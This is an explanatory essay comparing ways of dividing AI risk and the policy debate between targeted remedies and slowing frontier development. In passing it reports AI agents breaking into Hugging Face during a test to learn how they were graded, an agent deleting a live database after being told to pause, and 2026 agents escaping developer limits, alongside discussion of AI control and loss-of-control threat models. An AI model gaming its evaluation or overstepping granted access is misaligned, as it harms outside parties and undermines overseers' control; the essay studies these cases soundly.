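# Should AI risk be treated as one problem or as several separate risks?

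## What "AI risk" covers and the ways it has been divided

"AI risk" is a collective name for the harms that artificial intelligence could cause, including AI-run cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, mass job loss and systems that escape human control. People disagree about whether these are one problem or several.

The disagreement affects which measures a government should choose. Suppose a government has the money and legal authority for three or four measures. It could require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, pay engineers to repair flaws in widely used software, and insure workers whose jobs disappear. Each of these is a targeted remedy, meaning that it reduces one hazard (a source of possible harm). The government could instead choose a general remedy, such as slowing the development of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and hope to reduce many hazards together.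 On the separate-risks view, it should identify each hazard and give it its own remedy, while on the single-problem view it should treat the hazards together because they share a cause or call for a shared remedy.

### How one label came to cover so much

People worried about AI long before the term "AI risk" existed. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, traces the worry to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to computer scientists. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might fail to give a machine the purpose they intended. I. J. Good added in 1966 that a machine able to improve itself could do so repeatedly until people lost control of it.

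The phrase "AI risk" was at first closely tied to that concern. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a series of posts on the forum Less Wrong, used it to mean the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Later writers on such forums disagreed about what it should cover. Some wanted to reserve it for technical accidents, partly because a broader label might suggest to outsiders that all work on "AI risk" is equally worthwhile. Others replied that problems within the narrow meaning also differ in importance, and that there is no sharp line between accidents and misuse.

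In May 2023 the extinction meaning reached a mass audience. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble acknowledged a "broad spectrum" of risks and said that people found the most severe ones difficult to raise. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, separated immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation from the threat to human existence. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported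 that he also spoke of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-designed bioweapons. Hendrycks therefore saw several hazards behind the one sentence, and one of them, bioweapons, overlaps with pandemics, which the sentence names as a separate risk.

Objections came almost at once. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, reasoned that a "global priority" ought to be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and questioned whether extinction from AI belonged there. (Arvind Narayanan later set out a full case for separate remedies with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*.)

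### Cause, capability, harm and severity

Researchers have divided AI risk in several ways, commonly by cause. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse, misalignment and systemic risk to identify where someone could intervene. Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI system to do it, as when a criminal has a model write malware. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Systemic risk, in this general sense, is harm that arises from interactions among many people and systems without anyone in particular intending it, such as mass unemployment.

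AI risk can also be divided by dangerous capability. Grey and Segerie discuss several, including deception and autonomous replication. A model that can copy itself onto other computers is a hazard whether a criminal directs it or it acts against its developer's wishes, so one capability can add to the risks from both misuse and misalignment.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by kind of harm instead. Its five areas are misuse and crime; the integrity of information; critical systems such as hospitals and power supply; slow effects on society and on how people think; and catastrophic and existential risks. Synthetic video that falsely showed a candidate withdrawing from Ireland's 2025 presidential election goes under information integrity, regardless of who made it or why.

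Risks can also be divided by severity. Grey and Segerie range from individual and local harms, through catastrophes from which humanity could recover, to existential risks from which it never could, leaving no chance to learn from the failure. But thresholds vary between authors. Grey and Segerie call an event catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, while Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example.

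Turchin and Denkenberger also classify global catastrophic risks by how powerful the AI is, and argue that different catastrophes dominate at each level. Critch and Russell use a decision tree to sort risks by accountability. They ask whether one group is responsible for the technology, whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they foresaw harm, whether they intended it, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers lead to six types, from diffusion of responsibility, where no one is uniquely accountable, to weapons that states deploy on purpose. The tree includes harm from many systems interacting, whereas much of the earlier technical work assumed that large-scale harm must come from a single misaligned system.

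The same event can fall into a different category under each scheme. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour after one large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. The crash briefly erased about $1 trillion of market value. Critch and Russell class it as diffusion of responsibility, since the algorithms belonged to many firms. Chin treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because trading had shifted to software over years. It would rank low by severity, since the market recovered.

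How a risk is classified can also affect which remedy people consider. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The World Internet Conference cites that incident under catastrophic risks, although it lists cyberattacks under misuse and crime. Readers who see the incident as a crime will look for an attacker to stop, while those who see it as a loss of control will look at how OpenAI contained its agents.

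### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, collected these schemes in *The AI Risk Repository*. They gathered 17,288 records from academic databases, reference lists and experts. They screened 7,945 of these, stopping when software trained on their choices indicated that further screening would find little. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts recommended another 122 documents up to December 2025, and 31 qualified. The team extracted 1,725 risks from the resulting 74 frameworks.

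Part of the difficulty was that one term could cover risks with little in common. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking sensitive text from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The frameworks also overlapped only in part, so someone who relied on one could overlook risks listed in others. Slattery and colleagues built two classifications so that people can sort the same risks by origin and by effect. The causal classification sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The domain classification has seven areas of hazard and harm, divided into 24 subdomains. Both are needed because risks in the same subdomain can have different causes. For example, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" can lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems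 or plain failure, and a government would respond to each differently.

Even the domain classification separates some risks by cause rather than effect. It distinguishes disinformation, which someone spreads deliberately, from false information that a system generates by mistake.

Of the risks described in enough detail to classify, the frameworks attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people, with the rest mixed or unclear. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. These figures measure what authors wrote about and don't measure how often the harms occur. Many of the 1,725 entries restate one another, so a government would not need a separate remedy for each. The 24 subdomains are a better guide to the number of distinct risks.

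The repository's most awkward finding for the separate-risks view is that the average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. A government that adopted a typical published list would miss two-thirds of the subdomains without knowing it. Someone on the separate-risks side can answer that the repository fixes this by supplying a longer list. That seems right, but Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks interact, and one needs to know this before choosing between a list and a general remedy.

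### Six risks on seven dimensions

Chin describes a smaller set of six catastrophic risks in more detail, using seven dimensions for each. Intent is whether someone means to do harm. Competency is whether the harm comes from a system succeeding at something unwanted or failing at something wanted. Entity is whether people, AI systems or both cause the harm, and polarity is whether one agent causes it or several do by interacting. Linearity is whether the harm comes from a direct chain of events or from feedback loops and cascades. Reach is whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and order is whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

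| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
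| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent or variable | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First or variable |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

(Chin gives both values for two of the entries on gradual loss of control.)

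Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. In Chin's sudden version, one system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and acts on plans that end in catastrophe. In the gradual version, many systems take over work and decisions until people have lost their autonomy. The two versions share a name, but the sudden one matches cyber offence on five of the seven dimensions and the gradual one on at most three.

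The remedies also differ. For sudden loss of control, Chin places them mainly upstream, in the development of the model, where developers should halt before a model comes near dangerous levels of automated research. That is hard to do for the gradual version, because the hazard is general usefulness, which people want. Most of the protection then has to come from downstream defence, which is placed where the harm would occur (a network, a DNA supplier, a labour market) rather than in the model. For example, the World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform's new safeguards included separating development databases from live ones, which protects the data even if the agent goes on ignoring instructions.

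Chin also draws a pathway from hazard to harm for each risk. This is close to what security specialists call a threat model, which specifies who or what acts, by what steps and against what target. Chin avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear attacker.

Some of the table's entries are debatable, and Chin concedes that the dimensions are subjective. For instance, the table calls the reach of a biological weapon "internalised", which is odd because most of its victims would have no part in making or using it. Chin analyses the six risks one at a time but warns that they may occur together in practice. In Chin's example, an AI race helps bring about an authoritarian regime, which then uses AI to attack an autonomous weapons system.

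### The International AI Safety Report

The division with the widest official backing is coarser. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They use three categories with eight risks between them:

- malicious use: criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
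- malfunctions: unreliability and loss of control
- systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy

Bengio, who chaired the work, had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, so one can evidently regard extinction from AI as a single priority and still find eight headings useful.

The list omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. Its "systemic risks" come from the widespread use of AI across society. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which can include a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Laws and company frameworks contain further lists.

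These schemes differ most in where they place competition among AI developers. The repository lists it as one of 24 subdomains. Chin treats it as the source of geopolitical risk. Grey and Segerie leave it out of their categories and call it an amplifier, which makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. If they are right, competition is close to being a common cause of several hazards, and removing it would reduce all of them. Listing it as just one risk among many would then hide the strongest reason for a general remedy.

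### Three questions for each case

Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy of risks is useful when it helps people identify new risks or helpful interventions. They point out that one could sort every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number, but nobody would learn anything from it.

The World Internet Conference tries to meet the second of those demands by ranking situations by urgency and potential consequences. It recommends rapid response for fast-spreading but local harms, long-term monitoring for slow and widespread ones, and safeguards before release for fast, irreversible ones; the rest can go to routine management. This ranking helps a government decide what to do first, but deciding whether one measure could address several hazards requires three further questions.

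AI risks can be divided by cause. If one harm comes from a criminal's intent and another from a flaw in training, catching the criminal will not fix the flaw. If both result from the same rushed release, a slower release might reduce both. However, a shared cause justifies a general remedy only if someone can remove that cause without unacceptable drawbacks.

A remedy that looks sensible when one risk is considered alone can make another worse. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them and defenders repair them, so removing that ability would hinder both.

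Grey and Segerie think that AI hazards commonly compound one another, and give this as a reason why isolated safety measures often fall short. Hazards with separate causes may still need joint treatment if one makes another more likely or weakens the defences against it. Where one harm leads to another, a targeted remedy that stops the first may be enough to prevent the second, so joint treatment need not mean slowing AI development.

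## The proposal to address each risk separately: AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for the separate-risks view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades while people stayed in control of them. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), explains that "normal" does not mean "mundane" or "predictable".

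The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" describes a worldview and says that it does not answer every counterargument. It discusses accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks in turn. Its argument about misuse is the most relevant to the choice of remedies. The main example is phishing, in which someone sends a deceptive email to obtain a password or get the reader to open a harmful file.

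### The phishing example

Suppose an attacker uses AI to break into a large company. The attacker scans social media with it, picks out employees who have posted personal details, sends each of them a tailored message, and logs in to accounts with the passwords they send back. The attacker's program divides the work and passes it to the model piece by piece. A request for a persuasive email gives the model no way to distinguish marketing from phishing. The email is harmful because of its role in the plan, which only the attacker's program contains.

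Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. A developer could train the model to refuse every request for a persuasive email, but then it would be useless to honest people who write such emails for a living. If the model refuses only requests that look suspicious, attackers can make theirs look innocent. The developer could also supply the context, for instance by letting the model read a user's personal files and search history to judge the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks "least privilege", a basic rule of computer security under which each person or program gets only the access it needs. A model with access to everyone's private data would also give thieves a new way to steal it.

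Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to rely mainly on downstream defences, which do not act on the AI that wrote the email. Email services can filter out suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious websites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and employers can train their staff. Engineers developed these measures over decades against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the measures need to be strengthened against AI-enabled attacks but not changed in principle.

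The example is convincing about the email and less so about the rest of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of the steps is inherently malicious, but logging in with stolen passwords surely is, and a model could reasonably refuse to do it. Refusing would achieve little, since an attacker who already has the password can easily log in without AI. They also say little about the company that runs the model, which can look at all the requests from one account and may notice a pattern that no single request reveals. A determined attacker could get around this by spreading the work over several accounts or running a model privately, so monitoring would mostly catch careless people. Narayanan and Kapoor are not against training models to refuse, and they describe a similar effect there, saying it creates friction for casual attackers.

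### Defenders need capable AI too

The 2025 essay uses fuzzing as an example of how AI helps defenders. Fuzzing tests software by automatically feeding it large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks. Google added language models to its fuzzing tools and found security problems in open-source software more effectively than before. If developers made their models useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose this help, while well-funded attackers could train their own models.

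Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore judge a capability by the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it helps attackers or defenders more. In 2025 they thought that access to powerful AI often shifts the balance towards defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them. This depends on whether defenders do fix the flaws they find. The balance can also differ from one field to another, which is a reason to consider the fields separately.

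People can accept this argument without believing that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the comparison with earlier tools and the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Yet it endorses much of the policy in *AI as Normal Technology* because, if AI is dangerous, it is even more important not to slow down defenders while adversaries speed up.

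### When a remedy for one risk worsens another

Much of the case against a general remedy concerns what Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, which covers policies that limit how many people, companies or countries can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls on computer chips, licences for building powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These policies make sense to someone who fears superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because governments can monitor a few developers much more easily than thousands.

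But the same policies concentrate power. They reduce competition and leave many businesses and public services dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw exposes all of them. Similarly, in the 2000s a single piece of malware could spread among many computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on restriction is also poorly prepared if someone leaks a model or an adversary learns to build one. And when only a few companies have the most capable models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to do some kinds of safety research.

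Releasing open-weight models spreads defensive tools widely and keeps any one company from becoming too powerful, but if superintelligence is possible, releasing them could also put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise between the two approaches would work, because one requires central control of AI and the other requires spreading it out.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments begin with measures that help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and more openness from developers. All of these contribute to what they call resilience, a society's capacity to cope with harm. Promoting open-weight models helps if AI is normal but may hurt if it isn't. They would still pursue it, cautiously, while preparing to change course.

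The conflict is a problem both for anyone who wants to reduce every risk at once by restricting AI and for a government that gives each risk to a separate agency. An agency responsible only for market power would favour open-weight models, and one responsible only for loss of control would favour licences. Each remedy would be sensible for its own hazard, but nobody would be responsible for noticing that the two work against each other. Someone has to assess the hazards together, even if the remedies turn out to be separate.

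### Competition, one sector at a time

If competition among developers makes every hazard worse, reducing competition might be better than treating the hazards one by one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long raced to cut corners on safety and that governments know how to end such races. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all raced this way because they didn't have to pay for the harm that poor safety did to workers or customers. Regulators stopped the races by making the companies pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI races will likewise differ from sector to sector, and that each needs regulation designed for its sector.

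Their evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had its licence revoked and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause commercial success here, although these are too few companies to establish that. They give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to build more compelling feeds, and neither the market nor regulators did much about it, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm.

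Sector regulation works best when the harm happens inside a sector, such as transport or medicine. It is much less clear which regulator would be responsible for an accident at an AI company testing an unreleased model. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were more concerned about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it, and they have since revised their view of the dangers in development.

### Is the list of risks endless?

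A more general difficulty for the separate-risks view is that someone has to know what the risks are. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) raises this difficulty in response to the 2025 essay. Derek Thompson, a journalist, agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 summary in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, he regards AI as abnormal because it produces risks that even its developers do not foresee. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

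In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, places the burden on companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has only partly worked, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that hostile states can match the best models within months.

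"AI as Normal Technology" does not reject every restriction on developers. It calls American export controls on chips modest but not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also says that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in the resilience their proposal calls for. This is because the US federal government works badly and because it is easier to justify acting against AI companies than against society at large. If that continues, they expect governments to end up taking extraordinary measures anyway. This is a serious practical weakness of the separate-risks view, since a government needs a dozen competent, funded agencies to carry out a dozen targeted remedies, whereas a general remedy may require power over only a few companies.

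Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give their fullest answer in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) had escaped their developers' limits. They try to find a middle ground between the many people in AI safety who saw the incidents as failures of alignment and the many security specialists who attributed them to companies neglecting basic precautions.

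Kapoor and Narayanan think people in AI safety treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume an "endless list of risks" would follow from it. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather name the specific risks and build defences against each. The most urgent is cyberattack, because an agent can carry one out autonomously. They also name biological risks and military AI.

Opponents of this proposal who call the list of risks endless could mean two things. They could mean that a rogue agent could cause a great many different harms. Many of those harms depend on the same few steps, so this is less of a problem than it seems. To steal money, copy itself to other machines or shut down a hospital, an agent would have to break into a computer, so better network security would make all three harder. Opponents could also mean, as Thompson worried, that nobody can complete the list, since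 naming cyberattacks, biological risks and military AI does not help with a danger that no one has thought of.

Addressing risks separately also requires a rule for deciding which ones to include. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before better measurements ruled out an impact. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observation would not settle whether it will happen.

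The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the distinction. The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, notes that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. These comparisons are a fair warning against waiting for certainty. However, Narayanan and Kapoor did not recommend ignoring misalignment. They wanted governments to fund research to reduce the uncertainty, and to adopt defences that would be useful whatever the research found.

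### What they got wrong in 2025

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge several mistakes in their first essay. They paid too little attention to the dangers that arise while a company develops and tests a model, before its wide release, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed what they call jaggedness, AI's tendency to be much better at some tasks than others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity.

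The first mistake affects the argument most. In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that deployment is slow wherever errors would have serious consequences. Slow deployment would give regulators time to respond, but not if a model can do harm during a test, before it is deployed.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and considers breaking traffic laws or stealing the paperclips. The paper argues that the robot's makers would shut it down and redesign it, so such a system would never get to make important decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents failed a test in a loosely similar way when they broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. That failure harmed an outside company during the kind of early testing that was supposed to keep dangerous systems out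 of the world.

The mistake about precautions matters because the 2025 essay relied on companies' self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that market forces would be the main reason people stayed in control of AI, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. In 2026 they still thought that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI had not used them adequately.

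They now put more weight on AI control, which means limits and monitoring that keep an agent from doing harm even if it is misaligned. They want more research on control, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that people use them. They expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

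They also propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, as a way to "pace the frontier", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used in calling for slower development. These standards would apply to whatever a company builds and could reduce both accidents and loss of control, which makes them closer to a general remedy than anything in the argument about phishing.

Kapoor and Narayanan say other parts of the framework have held up. For example, they had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, and they note that the rogue agents of 2026 attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their actions.

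### Where the risk attaches

Kristian Stout (2026) reaches a similar position from economics and law in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a short opinion piece with no new data. He works on innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation, and published the piece in May 2026 on an associated blog, *Truth on the Market*.

Stout was answering a post by Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress. As Stout describes it, Ball sees a strong case against regulating AI broadly before any harm has occurred, but also thinks highly capable systems may pose risks that are hard to dismiss, especially in cyber operations and biosecurity. Ball asks how to take those risks seriously without heavy-handed control.

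Stout thinks this framing still leaves "AI" as one thing for governments to regulate. He would first ask where a risk "attaches". In most of the cases that worry people, he argues, the risk comes from someone being able to obtain a particular capability and use it under particular conditions, not from the mere existence of a model. If policymakers forget this, any single risk can serve as a reason to oversee everything.

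Stout mainly criticises a proposal for independent verification organisations. A government would set safety goals and license private bodies to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies could choose to take part, and those that passed would gain a better reputation and, in some cases, legal protection. Stout objects that the verifiers would need access to private systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so the scheme would bring back much of the state oversight it was supposed to avoid. Companies would also pay the bodies that judged them, as banks paid credit-rating agencies. More fundamentally, he objects that the verifiers would assess whole systems, and reassess them whenever they changed, even though the worry is the misuse of a few capabilities.

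Stout suggests monitoring who uses the most sensitive capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on new customers. He also wants clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. He claims only that this approach acts at the point where misuse happens, not that it is obviously right.

The proposal is sensible for misuse but does little about misalignment. Two months after the piece appeared, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. An identity check on customers would not have stopped them, though an outside body that examined OpenAI's whole testing system might have found the weakness. "Where does the risk attach?" is a good question, but the answer can be the system or the company.

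Stout would control access to a capability, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly protect the target, as in the phishing example. The difference matters for open-weight models. Nobody can check the identity of a person who runs a downloaded model at home, but a company's email filter works regardless of where the attacker got the model.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

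People who object to the broad label often treat two claims as one. They say that the label draws attention away from specific harms, such as biased hiring software or job losses, and that it leads governments to the wrong remedy. Either claim could be true without the other. A government might pay close attention to phishing but still try to prevent it by restricting models, or it might choose good remedies for a few risks and ignore the rest.

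Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the first claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, under the title *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

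Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others headlines about its benefits. They then asked how concerned the participants were about different risks. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have become less worried about those harms.

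The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms stayed high. Participants were much more worried about present problems than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on Less Wrong, cites the result as evidence that people who worry about one danger from AI do not usually worry less about the others.

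This is good evidence, from a large sample, against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But survey participants can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, whereas parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Legislators or funders may therefore neglect present harms even if voters care about all the risks. To find out, researchers would have to compare budgets, grants and laws over time. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage.

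Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action. In their message tests, concern about AI rose more when the messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. These findings give campaigners a reason to talk about specific hazards even if they would prefer a general remedy, but they are not evidence about which remedy works.

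The claim about wrong remedies is harder to test, and the evidence for it is mostly examples. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI-assisted bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already widely available online. In their view, calling it an AI risk encourages governments to restrict models when they should be restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment. This could well happen, but governments can use the label without making that mistake. It matters more whether a targeted remedy exists and works, which has to be checked for each hazard.

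### An agent that finds its own way

The most serious objection to the separate-risks view is that separate defences would not be enough against an agent that is both misaligned and more capable than the people defending against it. Defenders can block every route to harm they think of, but a sufficiently capable agent would find another. The only reliable protection would then be to make sure that the agent didn't want to do harm, or not to build it.

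The AI Futures Project makes this case against the phishing example in particular. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, because control buys time to find better solutions. But it argues that ordinary computer security depends on assumptions that a superintelligence would break. People can normally be sure that their spam filter is not plotting against them. They can also assume that an attacker will not spend a government's resources on them personally, and that hackers cannot overthrow the legal system that protects their data.

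To explain the difference, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who said that a good password is enough against every attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies do face opponents like Mossad, and they still check whether their own staff are loyal even though they have good computer security. The group argues that people who build very capable AI likewise cannot avoid the problem of alignment by building better defences around the AI.

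Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent a capable system from gaining much power. A company can give an agent access only to the files and tools it needs, set up circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and make its actions reversible. Defenders can also use AI, and they have the advantage of being able to inspect the inside of their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI will ever be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with AI.

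The first of these replies best answers the problem of the unlisted route. An agent with no internet connection can't attack a hospital over the internet, even if nobody had thought of hospitals as a target. But this also means the reply doesn't depend on the separate-risks view. A limit on what an agent can reach may protect against cyberattack, theft and sabotage at once, because it restricts the agent and doesn't target any one kind of harm.

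It is less certain whether such limits will hold. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capabilities if people invest in it, and they regard the incidents of 2026 as evidence that warning signs come early. But an agent that hid its actions well would not appear among the known cases, so those cases may make rogue agents look clumsier than they are. The agents' clumsiness is evidence about the models of mid-2026, but weaker evidence about later ones. The optimism also depends on companies using known methods, and a year earlier the two had wrongly assumed that companies would.

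The AI Futures Project's objection applies with full force only to an agent far more capable than those defending against it. Downstream defences can still prevent a great deal of harm from criminals and from agents near the level of those in the 2026 incidents. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will pass that level, and whether defenders with AI of their own would keep up.

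Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the same downstream defences to work against both misuse and misalignment. If a power company repairs a flaw in its network, the repair keeps out both criminals and rogue AI agents, and the company doesn't need to know which is trying to get in. Narayanan and Kapoor are the leading advocates of separate remedies, but this one is partly shared. It works against different causes because it protects one target, so it does nothing for someone who loses a job to AI or for a laboratory that receives an order for dangerous DNA. For such defences, it makes more sense to separate risks by where the harm would occur than by whether a person or an AI system would cause it.

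## The proposal to slow all frontier development: Amodei's essays of 2026

In early 2026, Dario Amodei recommended separate remedies for different AI risks, but by the autumn he was asking the whole AI industry to slow down. As head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, he sees evidence about frontier models that most commentators don't. His list of hazards hardly changed over the year, so it is easier to see what changed his mind about the remedy.

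### January: five risks with separate defences

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January, Amodei asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as people do. He then lists five kinds of risk that should worry a national security adviser.

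| Risk | What could happen | Defences he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems act against people, in the worst case taking control of the world | Train models to hold good values; inspect their inner workings; monitor them and publish problems; pass transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | Unskilled people gain the ability to kill millions, above all with biological weapons | Block dangerous answers; pass transparency laws, then narrower rules; improve detection, vaccines and protective equipment |
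| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for surveillance, propaganda or autonomous weapons | Deny advanced chips to China; equip democracies with AI but limit its use at home; build an international taboo; watch AI companies closely |
| Economic disruption | Many people lose their jobs, and a few become extremely rich | Collect better data; encourage firms to do more with the same staff; reassign workers; give more to charity; tax progressively |
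| Indirect effects | Very rapid progress has consequences that nobody foresaw | Use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent them |

Amodei wanted governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". Regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. It also binds people who doubt the risks, and they may turn out to be right. He therefore preferred to start with transparency laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results, then add narrower rules as evidence came in.

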